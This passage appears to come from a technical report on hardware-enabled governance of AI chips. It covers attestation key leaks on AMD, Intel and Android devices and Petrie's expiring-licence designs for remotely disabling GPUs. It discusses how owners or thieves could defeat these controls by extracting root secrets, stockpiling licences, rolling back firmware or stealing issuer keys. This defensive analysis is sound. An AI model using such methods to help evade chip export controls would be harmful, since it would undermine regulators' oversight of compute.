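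Both versions rely on the provider's guards and records. If a technician extracts a key inside an approved building, the forgeries will carry an approved identifier. A dishonest operator could also take a listed machine out of the building. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that it would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. *Mind the Gap*, a longer account from Flashbots, adds that providers need to reset a machine's identifier, or have it revoked, when they retire or sell the machine.

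For AI chips, the operator of the data centre may be the suspect. The owner in Johor could keep endorsing the H100 after it had been moved to Shenzhen, so a regulator would want the endorsement to come from someone else, such as an inspector or an independent landlord who controls access to the building.

Approved lists also make a network less open. The WireTap paper, which describes a related attack on older Intel servers, recommends that networks stop letting arbitrary participants join as trusted machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, reads this as an argument against open membership itself, since whoever keeps the list decides who can take part. Its survey of the large cloud companies found that Microsoft and Amazon sign statements that a machine is running in their clouds. Google had no equivalent for its standard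 Intel and AMD confidential machines, so a person could run Google's published firmware at home and get an attestation that looked the same as one from Google's data centre.

Intel's endorsements could make lists less exclusive by letting smaller hosting companies vouch for machines on the same terms as the largest ones, but the tools had not shipped when the engineer wrote. Even with those tools, a university hosting a few GPUs itself would have to persuade verifiers to accept its signature, or move the machines into the building of a company the verifiers already trusted.

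## Renewing keys after a leak: AMD servers, Intel servers and Android phones

Revoking a certificate suited the TEE.fail case, in which one machine's key had leaked. It is a poor response to a firmware flaw, because every machine with that firmware is vulnerable and most belong to honest owners. Makers of processors and phones prefer to renew the keys instead. The maker releases repaired firmware, each chip that installs it obtains a new key, and verifiers stop accepting the old version. A thief who copied an old key can no longer use it, and an honest owner regains trust by installing the update.

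Renewal fails if the thief also has the permanent secret that the new keys depend on. In May, Shen and Qin (2026) reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they had extracted this secret from an AMD server processor.

### Intel's recovery procedure

A server's trusted computing base (TCB) is everything its protections depend on. On an Intel server, it includes the start-up firmware, or BIOS, and the microcode, which is low-level code inside the processor. For TDX, Intel's technology for protecting virtual machines, it also includes a software module that manages those machines. Intel calls renewing these components TCB recovery, a process with six steps. Intel started three recoveries between May 2025 and February 2026, according to its *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*.

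1. Intel discloses the flaws and releases repaired components. On the same day it publishes new reference data, which list the versions that count as up to date, and starts issuing new machine certificates.
2. The operator of each server installs the repairs. Some load while the server is running. Others come in a new BIOS, which the operator gets from the server's manufacturer and installs with a restart.
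3. If the repair changes the microcode, the processor derives a new machine key, because that key depends on version numbers as well as on the machine's own secret. The operator obtains a certificate for the new key from Intel.
4. Operators and verifiers who keep local copies of certificates and reference data refresh them.
5. Verifiers compare the versions in each attestation with the reference data and decide whether to accept a machine that is out of date.
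6. Twelve months after the disclosure, Intel makes the new reference data the default.

During those twelve months, each verifier chooses which data to use. Unrepaired machines count as out of date from the first day under the "early" data, but only after a year under the default. The recovery of 10 February 2026, which covers only TDX, becomes the default on 10 February 2027.

Intel allows the delay because many honest machines take time to update. It warns that if their status changed to "out of date" at once, a service could lose a large percentage of its users. Operators can also arrange a shorter grace period themselves. Intel advises those who want the longest such period to download the existing reference data the day before the new data appear. The saved copy typically stays valid for 30 days, and the operator installs the repairs in the meantime. An out-of-date revocation list was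 a weakness after TEE.fail, but here the operator keeps out-of-date reference data on purpose. Anyone exploiting the flaw gets the same extra time as honest operators.

A verifier can accept some outdated machines and refuse others. Intel recommends checking a machine's status, then the date of its version, then the security advisories that apply. For example, a hospital could accept a server that is three weeks behind on a minor repair but refuse one with a flaw that exposes keys.

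Intel has made mistakes in both the reference data and the software that reads them. Its verification library could omit advisories about the TDX module, which undermined the last of these checks until Intel corrected the library in late 2025. An error in the reference data had the opposite effect, making honest servers look worse than they were. Such an error affects every machine of a given type, whereas a mistaken revocation can strand a single machine. According to Intel, from mid-May 2025 the early data required a BIOS update for one flaw when a microcode update loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Operators who had chosen the easier microcode update could not get the best result. Intel planned to correct the data for three processor families on 8 August, about twelve weeks after the error began, and for the others later. It told operators that they would still need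 to obtain new machine certificates after the correction, and told customers to refresh their saved data.

TCB recovery also requires a flaw that Intel can repair, which TEE.fail was not.

### AMD's version keys

AMD's EPYC server processors have a counterpart to TDX called SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). A hospital's H100 may sit in a server that uses it. A small security processor inside the main processor runs its own firmware and signs the attestations.

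In AMD's earlier systems this signing key never changed, so new firmware did not help once the key had leaked. Shen and Qin explain that an attacker could install old, flawed firmware, use the flaw to copy the key, and then sign reports that claimed any firmware version. AMD's SEV-SNP, which arrived with the third generation of EPYC processors (codenamed Milan), introduced a key that changes with the firmware. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines this key as unique to each combination of chip and firmware versions.

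The chip computes these keys with a hash function, a one-way function (like the one in disc players) that turns data into a number of fixed length. The chip starts from a root secret in its fuses and hashes it repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. If AMD had planned for only four versions, the scheme could look like this:

| Firmware version | Times the chip hashes the root secret | Version keys this firmware can compute |
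|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

Boot code that AMD builds permanently into the chip does the hashing. It passes the result to the firmware and locks the root secret, so the firmware should never be able to read that secret.

Suppose a flaw in version 2 lets an attacker copy that version's value, and AMD releases version 3. When an updated chip starts, the boot code hashes the root secret twice instead of three times. The attacker has the result of the third hash and would have to reverse that hash to get version 3's value. Reinstalling version 2 wouldn't help the attacker either, because the boot code would again hash three times and give the firmware the value the attacker already has.

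Newer firmware can compute older keys by hashing further. AMD uses this to let an updated machine sign as an older version when its operator needs it to.

The real chains are longer. On Milan, the bootloader, the security firmware and the microcode each have a version number from 0 to 255. The chip works through a chain for the bootloader, uses the result to start a chain for the security firmware, and then does the same for the microcode. A new version of any of the three therefore changes the final key. Between chains, the chip adds a fixed prefix before hashing so that a value from one chain cannot be used in the next.

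To check a signature, a verifier needs a certificate for that chip and those versions. AMD's online service creates one, valid for seven years, for anyone who supplies the chip's identifier and the version numbers. Customers can request certificates for versions that AMD has not yet released, so that they can update without waiting for a certificate. A certificate for version 2 remains valid after version 3 comes out, so the verifier has to check the version numbers itself and refuse old ones.

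AMD relied on this system when researchers found that some of its processors did not properly check the signatures on microcode, which let an attacker with administrator rights load malicious microcode. AMD released new microcode, along with new security firmware for some platforms. A customer's virtual machine can use an attestation to confirm that the server has the fix.

### The root secret extracted in 2026

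Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, extracted the root secret from a Milan processor using only software. Earlier researchers had obtained such secrets by tampering with the hardware, a kind of attack AMD does not promise to resist. The new attack requires control of the server's host software and start-up firmware, but SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from an operator who has that control.

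An attacker who has the root secret can compute every key in the chain. The attacker can then forge a report that a server runs the newest firmware when it runs something else, or when no protected server exists. Verifiers can't prevent this by requiring the latest version. When AMD releases a new one, the attacker can compute its key as easily as the chip can, and AMD's service will supply a matching certificate because the chip is genuine.

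Shen and Qin told AMD about the extraction on 8 April 2026. AMD replied three weeks later that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on an earlier stage that exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, says that this earlier stage is a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on later firmware.

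AMD's reply may reassure an owner who wants to keep intruders out of an updated server. It offers little to a customer who distrusts the owner, since the owner can reinstall firmware from before the 2021 repair. According to Shen and Qin, the version key itself protected SEV-SNP customers after 2021, because an attestation would reveal the old firmware. But an owner who has extracted the root secret can make the attestation show any version. The case that AMD set aside matters most in chip governance, where the owner is the main suspect.

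AMD has sometimes done more than its threat model requires. In December 2025, it released mitigations for a different attack, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though that attack needs physical access and so falls outside the model. Firmware could help in that case, but it cannot restore the secrecy of a root secret that has been copied.

### What verifiers can still do

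Each chip has its own root secret, so extracting one does not expose the others. The certificate behind a forged report identifies the chip, as Intel's certificates do, so a verifier who learns of the leak can refuse reports from that chip.

AMD's revocation list is badly suited to revoking a single chip. Standard lists identify a certificate by its serial number, and AMD's specification gives every version-key certificate the serial number zero. An entry for zero would therefore match every chip whose certificate comes from the same issuing key, which AMD uses for a whole product line. AMD could stop creating certificates for a chip whose key has leaked, but existing ones last seven years, and the owner may already have collected certificates for future versions.

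Some cloud providers sign with their own key, which could make a leak harder to trace. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a service from which providers request certificates and "hash sticks", the starting material for a chain of version keys. Shen and Qin note that the chip's own version key protects the provider's key during delivery. Somebody with the root secret could presumably obtain the provider's key too. If the provider uses that key on many servers, a forgery would reveal the provider but not which server leaked the key.

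An attestation cannot show whether somebody has extracted the secret of the chip that signed it, so a verifier that does not know about a leak cannot tell which chips to reject. It could refuse all Milan processors, including those of honest owners. If it trusts the operators, it could rely on approved lists like those that followed TEE.fail. It could also ask for a newer generation of processor, since Shen and Qin demonstrated the extraction only on Milan.

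Many of the repairs Shen and Qin propose would change the circuits or the permanent boot code, so they can protect only future chips. One would mix a fingerprint of the firmware into each key, much as Nvidia's GPUs do, so that altered firmware would get the wrong key. Shen and Qin note that an updated machine could then no longer sign as an older version, and AMD could no longer publish several releases under one version number.

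Intel's processors have a comparable secret, the root provisioning key. The heise online article *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Mark Ermolov, of the Russian security company Positive Technologies, read this key from an Intel processor after several years of work. Heise online considered an attack unlikely, however. Intel's factory reset would not repair such a leak, because it does not change the secrets stored in the fuses.

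### Android's shared keys

Android phones also sign attestations. A bank's app can request proof that its keys are in secure hardware and that nobody has altered the operating system. Google has required phones to support this since Android 8.0 (Bires 2022, *Upgrading Android Attestation*).

At first, manufacturers installed attestation keys in the factory, and many phones had the same key. The Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials*, part of the rules for Android 9, required manufacturers to put each key on enough phones that nobody could use it to identify a particular one. Manufacturers could comply by giving the same key to at least 100,000 phones of a model. Intel's EPID gave similar privacy without making devices share a secret.

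Google had to send the secret keys to manufacturers, who loaded them on the production line, so a key could leak from a factory without anyone opening a phone. Guardsquare (2026), a mobile security company, describes how people use leaked factory keys to make altered phones pass as unaltered ones.

Suppose a key shared by a batch of 100,000 phones leaks. Anyone with the key can impersonate an uncompromised phone until Google revokes its certificate. Revoking it makes all 100,000 phones fail attestation, and phones with factory keys have no way to replace them. The leak can be traced only to the batch, because signatures made with the key look the same whichever phone it came from.

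Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* describes how the company decides when to revoke leaked keys. Google looks for leaks in phones' attestations and on social media, and it takes reports from researchers. Every leaked key is eligible for revocation, and Google typically revokes it within several days. It usually waits longer if the affected phones can securely receive new keys, and it also considers the number of phones. Google's published revocation list also has a "suspended" status, which resembles Nvidia's certificate hold. A sample entry suspends a key because of a software bug.

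### Remote provisioning

Google's replacement, Remote Key Provisioning, gives each phone its own permanent key pair. The phone's secure hardware generates the pair and keeps the secret key, while the manufacturer sends the public key to Google. This is close to what O'Gara and colleagues want for AI chips.

The phone signs attestations for apps with temporary attestation keys rather than the permanent key. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the phone generates a supply of these temporary keys and uses the permanent key to sign a request for certificates. Google's server checks the request against the registered public key and returns the certificates. The phone assigns a different attestation key to each app, so two apps cannot compare certificates to discover that they are on the same phone. It requests more certificates when the current ones expire or the supply runs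 out.

In 2022 Bires expected certificates to last up to two months. By August 2026 the keys were changing every 14 days, according to Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026). A leaked attestation key is now useful for about two weeks at most, even against verifiers that never check the revocation list. If Google finds a serious flaw in a phone's software, it can also stop issuing certificates to phones running that software, then resume once their owners have installed a fix. A phone whose factory key was revoked could not recover this way.

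The change took longer than Google had planned. Remote provisioning was optional in Android 12, and Bires expected Android 13 to require it. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* lists remote provisioning as required in Android 15, but Google's guide for app developers describes support as optional in that version. Phones that launch with Android 16 can use only remote provisioning.

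Google also replaced the root certificate at the top of the chain. Remotely provisioned phones could switch because they fetch new certificates anyway. They began receiving certificates under the new root in February 2026 and were due to use it exclusively by 10 April. Older phones with factory keys must stay under the old root. Bayton warns that verifiers without the new root now reject most modern Android devices.

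Leaked factory keys therefore still have some value. The owner of an altered new phone can use one to present it as an older model, and a bank that serves customers with older phones has to accept the old root. The bank can at least tell which phones are under the old root and ask them for more evidence.

Google gave up some ability to trace leaks in exchange for privacy. The server that recognises a phone does not see the attestation keys Google certifies, and Google keeps no lasting record of the certificates it signs. If somebody extracts a phone's permanent secret and sells forged attestations, an investigator posing as a buyer can get the certificate revoked, but the certificate may not reveal which phone requested it, and the seller can fetch another. However, Google's guide states that a revocation can target a single phone, which presumably requires knowing which one.

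The certificate does carry one clue, an approximate count of the certificates Google issued to the phone in the last 30 days. The Android Open Source Project suggests that a count orders of magnitude above average may indicate abuse. A small seller could stay below that level.

### What has to stay secret

AMD's version keys and Google's remote provisioning both replace temporary keys but not the permanent secret. They differ in who else needs to hold that secret and what a thief can do with it.

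| | AMD servers | Android phones with remote provisioning |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent secret | Root secret in the chip's fuses | Device secret in the phone's secure hardware |
| Copy held by the maker | Almost certainly | Google needs only the public key |
| A temporary key leaks | Forgeries pass until verifiers refuse that firmware version | Forgeries pass until the certificate expires, in about two weeks at most |
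| The permanent secret leaks | The thief computes the key for any version without help | The thief has to ask Google for new certificates every two weeks |

AMD does not state in its specification that it keeps a copy of each chip's secret, but the certificate service would be hard to run without one. On Milan, a customer can request a certificate for any combination of four version numbers, three ranging from 0 to 127 and one from 0 to 255, which gives about 537 million possible keys per chip. AMD creates each certificate on request, so it must be able to compute the matching key from the root secret or something equivalent. Theft of those records would be as dangerous as theft of Intel's stored copies of processor secrets. Google's register contains public keys, so stealing a copy would not let anyone sign as a phone. The register does have to be accurate, because a dishonest manufacturer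 could enter phones that do not exist.

Both companies also have to keep their certificate-signing keys secret, because a thief with those keys could certify devices that don't exist, and renewing the keys of real devices would not prevent this.

Google has an advantage after a permanent secret leaks because the thief must keep requesting new certificates. Once Google identifies the phone, it can refuse the next request, and the remaining certificates expire within about two weeks. AMD's certificates last seven years, roughly 180 times as long. But Google's approach requires a phone to connect every two weeks, which would be awkward for a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet.

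Nvidia's GPUs are closer to AMD's servers in this respect, since the GPUs' identity certificates effectively never expire. If Nvidia issued two-week certificates instead, it could let a stolen GPU's certificate lapse, and the GPU would then fail attestation even with verifiers that never checked for revocation. It would still run its owner's models, though, unless the chip needed an unexpired licence to compute.

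## Licences that expire: designs for AI chips

An expiring licence, unlike an expiring certificate, affects the GPU itself, because the chip stops or slows down when its holder cannot get another.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to build a remote off switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block any stop signal. The issuer stops signing new licences, and the chip halts once it has used up those its owner already holds. The issuer does not have to find or contact the chip.

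James Petrie, who also worked on O'Gara and colleagues' paper, has published two designs for such a system. One would add licensing to existing chips through their firmware, and the other would build it into the circuits of future chips.

### The firmware design of 2024

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a licence as a small signed file containing the device ID of one chip, a licence ID, and an allowance of clock cycles. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU.

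O'Gara and colleagues list other ways a chip could measure its work, including energy, multiplications and data moved to memory. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. Clock cycles don't show whether a chip is training a language model or simulating the weather, but a system that only switches chips on or off doesn't need that information.

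The chip goes through these steps:

1. It checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and starts only if the signature is valid.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence with a matching device ID, a licence ID higher than any it has used before, and a sensible allowance (not a negative number, for example).
3. It checks the licence's signature with the regulator's public key. The firmware contains this key, so an owner who replaced it would invalidate the manufacturer's signature.
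4. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence ID and adds the allowance to its meter. Otherwise it reports that it needs a licence and refuses to compute.
5. As the chip runs, it subtracts clock cycles from the meter. At zero it halts and returns to step 2.

An owner can load several licences in advance, so an approved chip need not pause between them.

An owner might tamper with the meter to get free computing. Petrie suggests that the chip compare several clocks and discard the rest of its allowance if they disagree. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 such mechanisms, is sceptical of relying on chips' existing performance counters. Chipmakers designed these counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the firmware design, but expects them to require expensive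 equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

### Used licences and saved licences

To reject used licences, the chip has to keep a record of which ones it has used. If it keeps this record in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory, use a licence, and then restore the copy, so that the licence appears unused again. Having the chip sign the record would not prevent this, because the old copy also has a valid signature.

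Petrie's preferred solution is to record used licences in electronic fuses, which a chip can blow but cannot restore. Chips already use such fuses to record the oldest firmware version they may run. He thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare, though, which limits how many licences it can use in its lifetime. If each licence takes one fuse, weekly licences over five years need about 260 fuses. With 100 fuses, each licence would have to last at least 18 days, and with 30, about two months. Longer licences would mean that the issuer has to wait longer for a refusal to take effect.

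Restarts also use up fuses. In the basic design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance and has to begin another licence. A chip that restarted every week would use 100 fuses in less than two years, however long its licences were meant to last.

For chips without suitable memory, Petrie describes another method. Each time the chip starts, it creates a request containing a nonce, and the owner sends the request to the regulator to sign. The chip then needs no record of used licences, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

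Owners could also stockpile licences, because the licences have no date. An owner who expected the issuer to stop signing could leave some chips idle, collect their licences, and use them after the cutoff. Each licence works on only one chip, but an owner who had saved a month of licences for each of 10,000 chips could run them all for a month. Petrie suggests that the issuer require an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before providing more. If the issuer supplied four weekly licences and replaced each one only after use, the owner could never have more than four weeks of licences saved for a chip.

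An owner who has copied the chip's attestation key can defeat this precaution by falsely attesting that the chip has used its licences. The owner cannot create licences with the copied key, but can use it to build up a reserve of unused ones.

### Old firmware

A manufacturer's signature on firmware stays valid after the manufacturer releases a newer version. An owner could therefore try to reinstall a version from before licensing began. Chips with rollback protection prevent this by refusing any firmware below a minimum version number, which can only rise. The manufacturer can set the minimum on new chips before it sells them, but the owner of a chip already sold has to install the new firmware and raise the minimum.

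A smuggler has no reason to install the update. Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty, or of favourable treatment in future export decisions. These incentives would work on companies that want more chips from the same supplier, but not on someone who bought H100s from a smuggler and runs them on the firmware they came with.

A flawed firmware version causes a similar problem even after licensing has begun. If a bug lets owners skip the licence check, an owner who stays on that version can exploit it indefinitely. The issuer could require an update before signing the next licence, but this owner no longer needs a licence. On AMD's servers, an outside verifier can refuse old firmware, whereas here the old firmware has to enforce the rule against its owner. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would put enforcement in a separate "guarantee processor" that could block the AI chip unless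 its firmware was updated every three months, for example. A bug in the AI chip's firmware would not remove that deadline, although a bug in the guarantee processor might.

Petrie thought licensing would probably be simpler to write than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip would not have to detect what kind of work it was doing. But a company can undo its own limits by accident, as Nvidia did within weeks of introducing them, when it released a developer driver that removed the mining limit on some cards.

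According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 has the firmware checks and rollback protection the design needs, but Petrie could not tell how much secure memory is free. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. In April 2026, Ansari still described on-chip metering as plausible but lacking a working prototype.

### Thousands of locks in one chip

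The firmware design has a single lock, and an attacker who gets past it controls the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of locks instead. Small circuits called security blocks would be scattered among the chip's ordinary circuits. Each would do a simple but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right depending on the first digit of an address. If any block stopped working, the chip's calculations would go wrong.

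Every block acts independently. It has an allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, and it produces its own random nonce. The chip collects the nonces and sends them to the issuer, probably through its owner. The issuer returns a signed licence for each nonce it approves. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it permits and stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

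In the main version, a block stores no secret and needs only the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer builds permanently into the circuit. An owner who opened the chip and read every transistor would find nothing they could use to sign a licence.

The blocks are small. Petrie cites a signature circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator needs as few as 70 transistors, and he allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would have 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie expects them to take up about the same share of the chip's area.

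Petrie also calculates how likely a nonce is to repeat, which would let an owner reuse an old licence. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion licences. (His working has 1,000 blocks per chip, but his total is right only for 10,000.) A nonce is 128 bits long, so the chance that a new one matches one used in any of those licences is about one in 10²⁵.

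To use a chip without licences, an attacker would have to disable the checks in most of its blocks without damaging the work those blocks do. A focused ion beam can cut and rewire circuits, but most such machines can't edit features as fine as those on advanced chips. The attacker could also disturb the chip's voltage or fire a laser at it just as a block checks a signature. This is unreliable even against one circuit, and the attacker would have to repeat it against thousands that make their checks at different, random times.

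Ansari considers it a weakness that the blocks are spread over the surface of the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. The guarantee processor that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose would sit in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. This design is easier to shield, but an attacker who broke into the enclosure would face no further barriers.

Having many blocks also doesn't protect against a flaw they all share. If the circuit accepted some malformed signatures, the same attack would unlock all 10,000 blocks. And if the layout left some computing paths without blocks, an owner could rewrite software to use only those paths. Petrie recommends auditing the layout and using several kinds of block in each chip.

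Petrie describes a design but reports no test circuit. Chip designers would have to cooperate. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### Which chip is asking?

With random nonces, the issuer cannot tell which chip sent a request, because the nonce contains no identity and a block without a secret cannot sign it. A licence in the firmware design, by contrast, contains a device ID.

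A company with 1,000 approved chips could buy 100 stolen ones, switch off 100 of the approved chips, and send in nonces from the stolen chips instead. The issuer would receive the usual number of requests from an approved customer and sign them. The issuer would have limited how much computing the company can do, but would not have revoked the stolen chips. The company could also request licences for a chip in another country and pass them on to whoever holds it.

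One of Petrie's alternative blocks would solve this problem. It makes each nonce from a permanent block ID and a count of the licences it has used, instead of using a random number generator. Each licence then works only on the block with that ID, and the issuer can refuse to sign licences for any block on a stolen chip. The IDs can be public, because knowing one does not help an owner get a licence that the issuer won't sign. The issuer can therefore revoke individual chips without a secret in each one, provided that the owner cannot change a chip's IDs.

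The count has to be permanent, so daily licences over five years would use almost 2,000 fuses in every block. Blowing a fuse takes a higher voltage than the block normally uses, and Petrie warns that an attacker might disable the source of that voltage. If the count stopped rising but the block kept accepting licences, the owner could reuse one licence. A block could prevent this by including both a permanent ID and a random number in its nonce.

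### One message or a million licences

An issuer could instead use subset difference, the method used for high-definition discs, to send all chips a single message each day. The message would contain an unlocking key that only unrevoked chips could decrypt.

The comparison below assumes a million chips, 1,000 of them revoked. The sizes are calculated from the following assumptions and are not given by Petrie or by Naor and colleagues. The tree has 2²⁰ places, and each entry in the message takes 22 bytes, 16 for the encrypted key and six to identify the group. Subset difference needs about 1,250 entries on average for 1,000 randomly placed revocations, and 1,999 at most. A firmware-type licence takes 100 bytes, including a 64-byte signature, and a licence for one block is just the signature. Each chip renews its licence once a day.

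| | Broadcast message | Firmware licences | Circuit licences, 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data each chip receives | 28–44 kB | 0.1 kB | 640 kB |
| Data the issuer prepares each day | 28–44 kB | 100 MB | 640 GB |
| Secret values in each chip for this purpose | 211 | None | None |

The broadcast greatly reduces the data the issuer has to send in relative terms, but 100 MB a day is only about as much as a short video. Even 640 GB a day would fit through a good home internet connection. Signing would be more demanding in the circuit design, because the issuer would have to sign about 116,000 nonces a second. The broadcast saves data only when many chips can read the same copy, as on a disc. If every chip downloaded its own copy, the total traffic would be 28 to 44 GB, hundreds of times more than with firmware licences.

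Broadcasting also creates a shared secret that owners can leak. Suppose the eight players in the earlier tree are chips, and the issuer has revoked chip 3. The owner of chip 5 has extracted its keys and can read the day's unlocking key. Chips 3 and 5 both have the key for "everyone except 6", so the owner of chip 5 can encrypt the unlocking key for that group and send it to the owner of chip 3, whose chip decrypts it and unlocks. The same message would unlock almost any revoked chip. If the unlocking key itself appeared online, it would not reveal who leaked it, because every chip receives the same one.

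A licence issued for one chip's nonce does not work on any other chip. If the owner of chip 5 published all of that chip's licences, chip 3 would reject them because they do not match its own nonces. Chip 5 would also reject them if its owner tried to reuse them, because its blocks would by then have new nonces.

The issuer could sign each message to stop owners from repackaging the broadcast key. But once chips check signatures, the encryption adds little, because the issuer could simply send a signed list of the 1,000 revoked device IDs (about 8 kB at eight bytes each). Each chip could check the list for its own ID without needing any secret values.

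Either kind of broadcast permits every chip the issuer has not revoked, including a stolen one whose loss nobody has noticed. With individual licences, a thief has to apply for renewal and give the issuer a believable account of who is using the chip. A broadcast also cannot include a nonce chosen by the chip, because each chip would choose a different one. The chip therefore needs a trusted clock or a permanent count to reject old messages. With only a count, a chip revoked in March could still use any February messages it had not already used.

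### Sites without a network connection

The case for broadcasting is stronger at air-gapped data centres, where data may come in on a disc or memory stick but the operator is reluctant to let any out. The circuit design requires every chip to send out its nonces. Petrie estimates that this comes to roughly 10 kB per chip and acknowledges that operators may worry about stolen data. With 10,000 blocks and 16 bytes per nonce, it would be 160 kB. That is enough to hold passwords, keys or a long document, and a guard inspecting the data could not spot the theft, because encrypted data looks like random nonces.

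The firmware design needs broadcasting less. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a 2026 paper on the governance of openly released AI models, notes that chips can check licences entirely offline and that owners can renew them by physical delivery. Under Petrie's scheme, the site sends the regulator a list of device IDs and gets back a batch of licences. Four weekly licences for each of 10,000 chips come to 4 MB. The regulator can refuse to license individual chips, but if it also wants evidence that the site isn't stockpiling, the site will have to send out attestations.

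A broadcast would suit a military site that refused to disclose which chips it had. The issuer could send the site the same signed message it sent everyone else, and each chip would check whether it was on the revoked list. Encryption would be worthwhile only if the message also contained something secret, such as a new AI model.

### Theft of the issuer's key

Licensing moves the greatest risk from the chips to the issuer's signing key. *Resourced Authority*, a 2026 paper on governing AI agents through licences, calls this key "the locus of governance authority". A thief who copied it could license any chip that accepts its signatures, and could sell licences without sharing the key.

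A forged licence is identical to a real one, so the issuer might not notice that its signing key has been stolen. The firmware design offers one way to detect the theft. If a chip attests that it has used 60 licences but the issuer has signed only 40 for it, somebody else signed the other 20. This works only if the owner submits to attestation and has not copied the chip's key. A block with random nonces does not count the licences it has used, so it does not allow this check.

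Both of Petrie's papers suggest requiring signatures from several parties. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe arrangements in which any one of a group of governments can approve a licence, or a majority must, or all must. As an illustration, suppose three authorities each have one key. Each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and a separate 5% chance of being unavailable because its holder has lost it or refuses to sign. If these events are independent, the risks are:

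| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can forge licences | Chance that nobody can get a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring signatures from two of three authorities makes both risks lower than with a single key, which has a 5% chance of each. The risks would be higher if all three authorities kept their keys in the same model of security device and that model had a flaw. With suitable software, several parties can jointly produce one ordinary signature, so the blocks would not have to be larger.

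If the key were lost, every chip would stop when its last licence ran out and could never be restarted. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen, although a thief would need to decrypt it.

The circuit paper also proposes a different key for each batch of chips. If a million chips were divided into ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 100,000 of them. The separation helps little if the issuer keeps all ten keys in the same vault. Using separate keys also adds to manufacturing costs, so batches would probably be large. A permanent public key is part of the pattern that the factory prints on the silicon, and that pattern must change for each new key.

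After a theft, the firmware design is easier to repair. The manufacturer can release firmware with a new public key, and chips that install it will reject the thief's licences. Owners who want to use forged licences will not install it unless a separate processor blocks the chip until they do. In the circuit design, no update can change the public key, so the affected batch would accept the thief's licences for as long as the chips worked. The issuer's only remedy would be to replace the chips.

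The firmware design has a second master key, which the manufacturer uses to sign firmware. A thief with that key could sign a version with no licence check, no matter how many governments had to sign the licences. Petrie notes that a dishonest employee could also introduce a back door without stealing a key.

### If the algorithm fails

Instead of stealing the issuer's secret key, an attacker might compute it from the public key, which anyone can read from the chip. This should be impossible in practice, but official warnings in December 2026 gave designers reason to plan for it.

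On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported the next day that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed a new and valid discovery. Its chief technology officer would not identify the algorithms. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he described as a matter for "the domain of national security". This is less reassuring for chip licensing than for online banking, because a government might want to unlock smuggled chips, and Petrie's more ambitious goal is to withstand an attack by a government.

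Petrie's main block checks signatures with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which can use curves of various sizes. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes NSA guidance that operators should look for ECDSA on any curve other than P-384 and P-521, two of the larger ones. Petrie does not specify a curve, but the compact circuit he cites comes from smart card research and probably uses a curve smaller than P-384.

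Cryptographers disagree about what the NSA's list implies. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) inferred that the widely used 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) replied that the agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Garrett also notes that the NSA tends to approve only one algorithm of each type, and that leaving the others out does not mean they are insecure. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), security specialist Bruce Schneier has since heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, is broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can include attacks too expensive for most people to carry out. No official statement identifies the curve.

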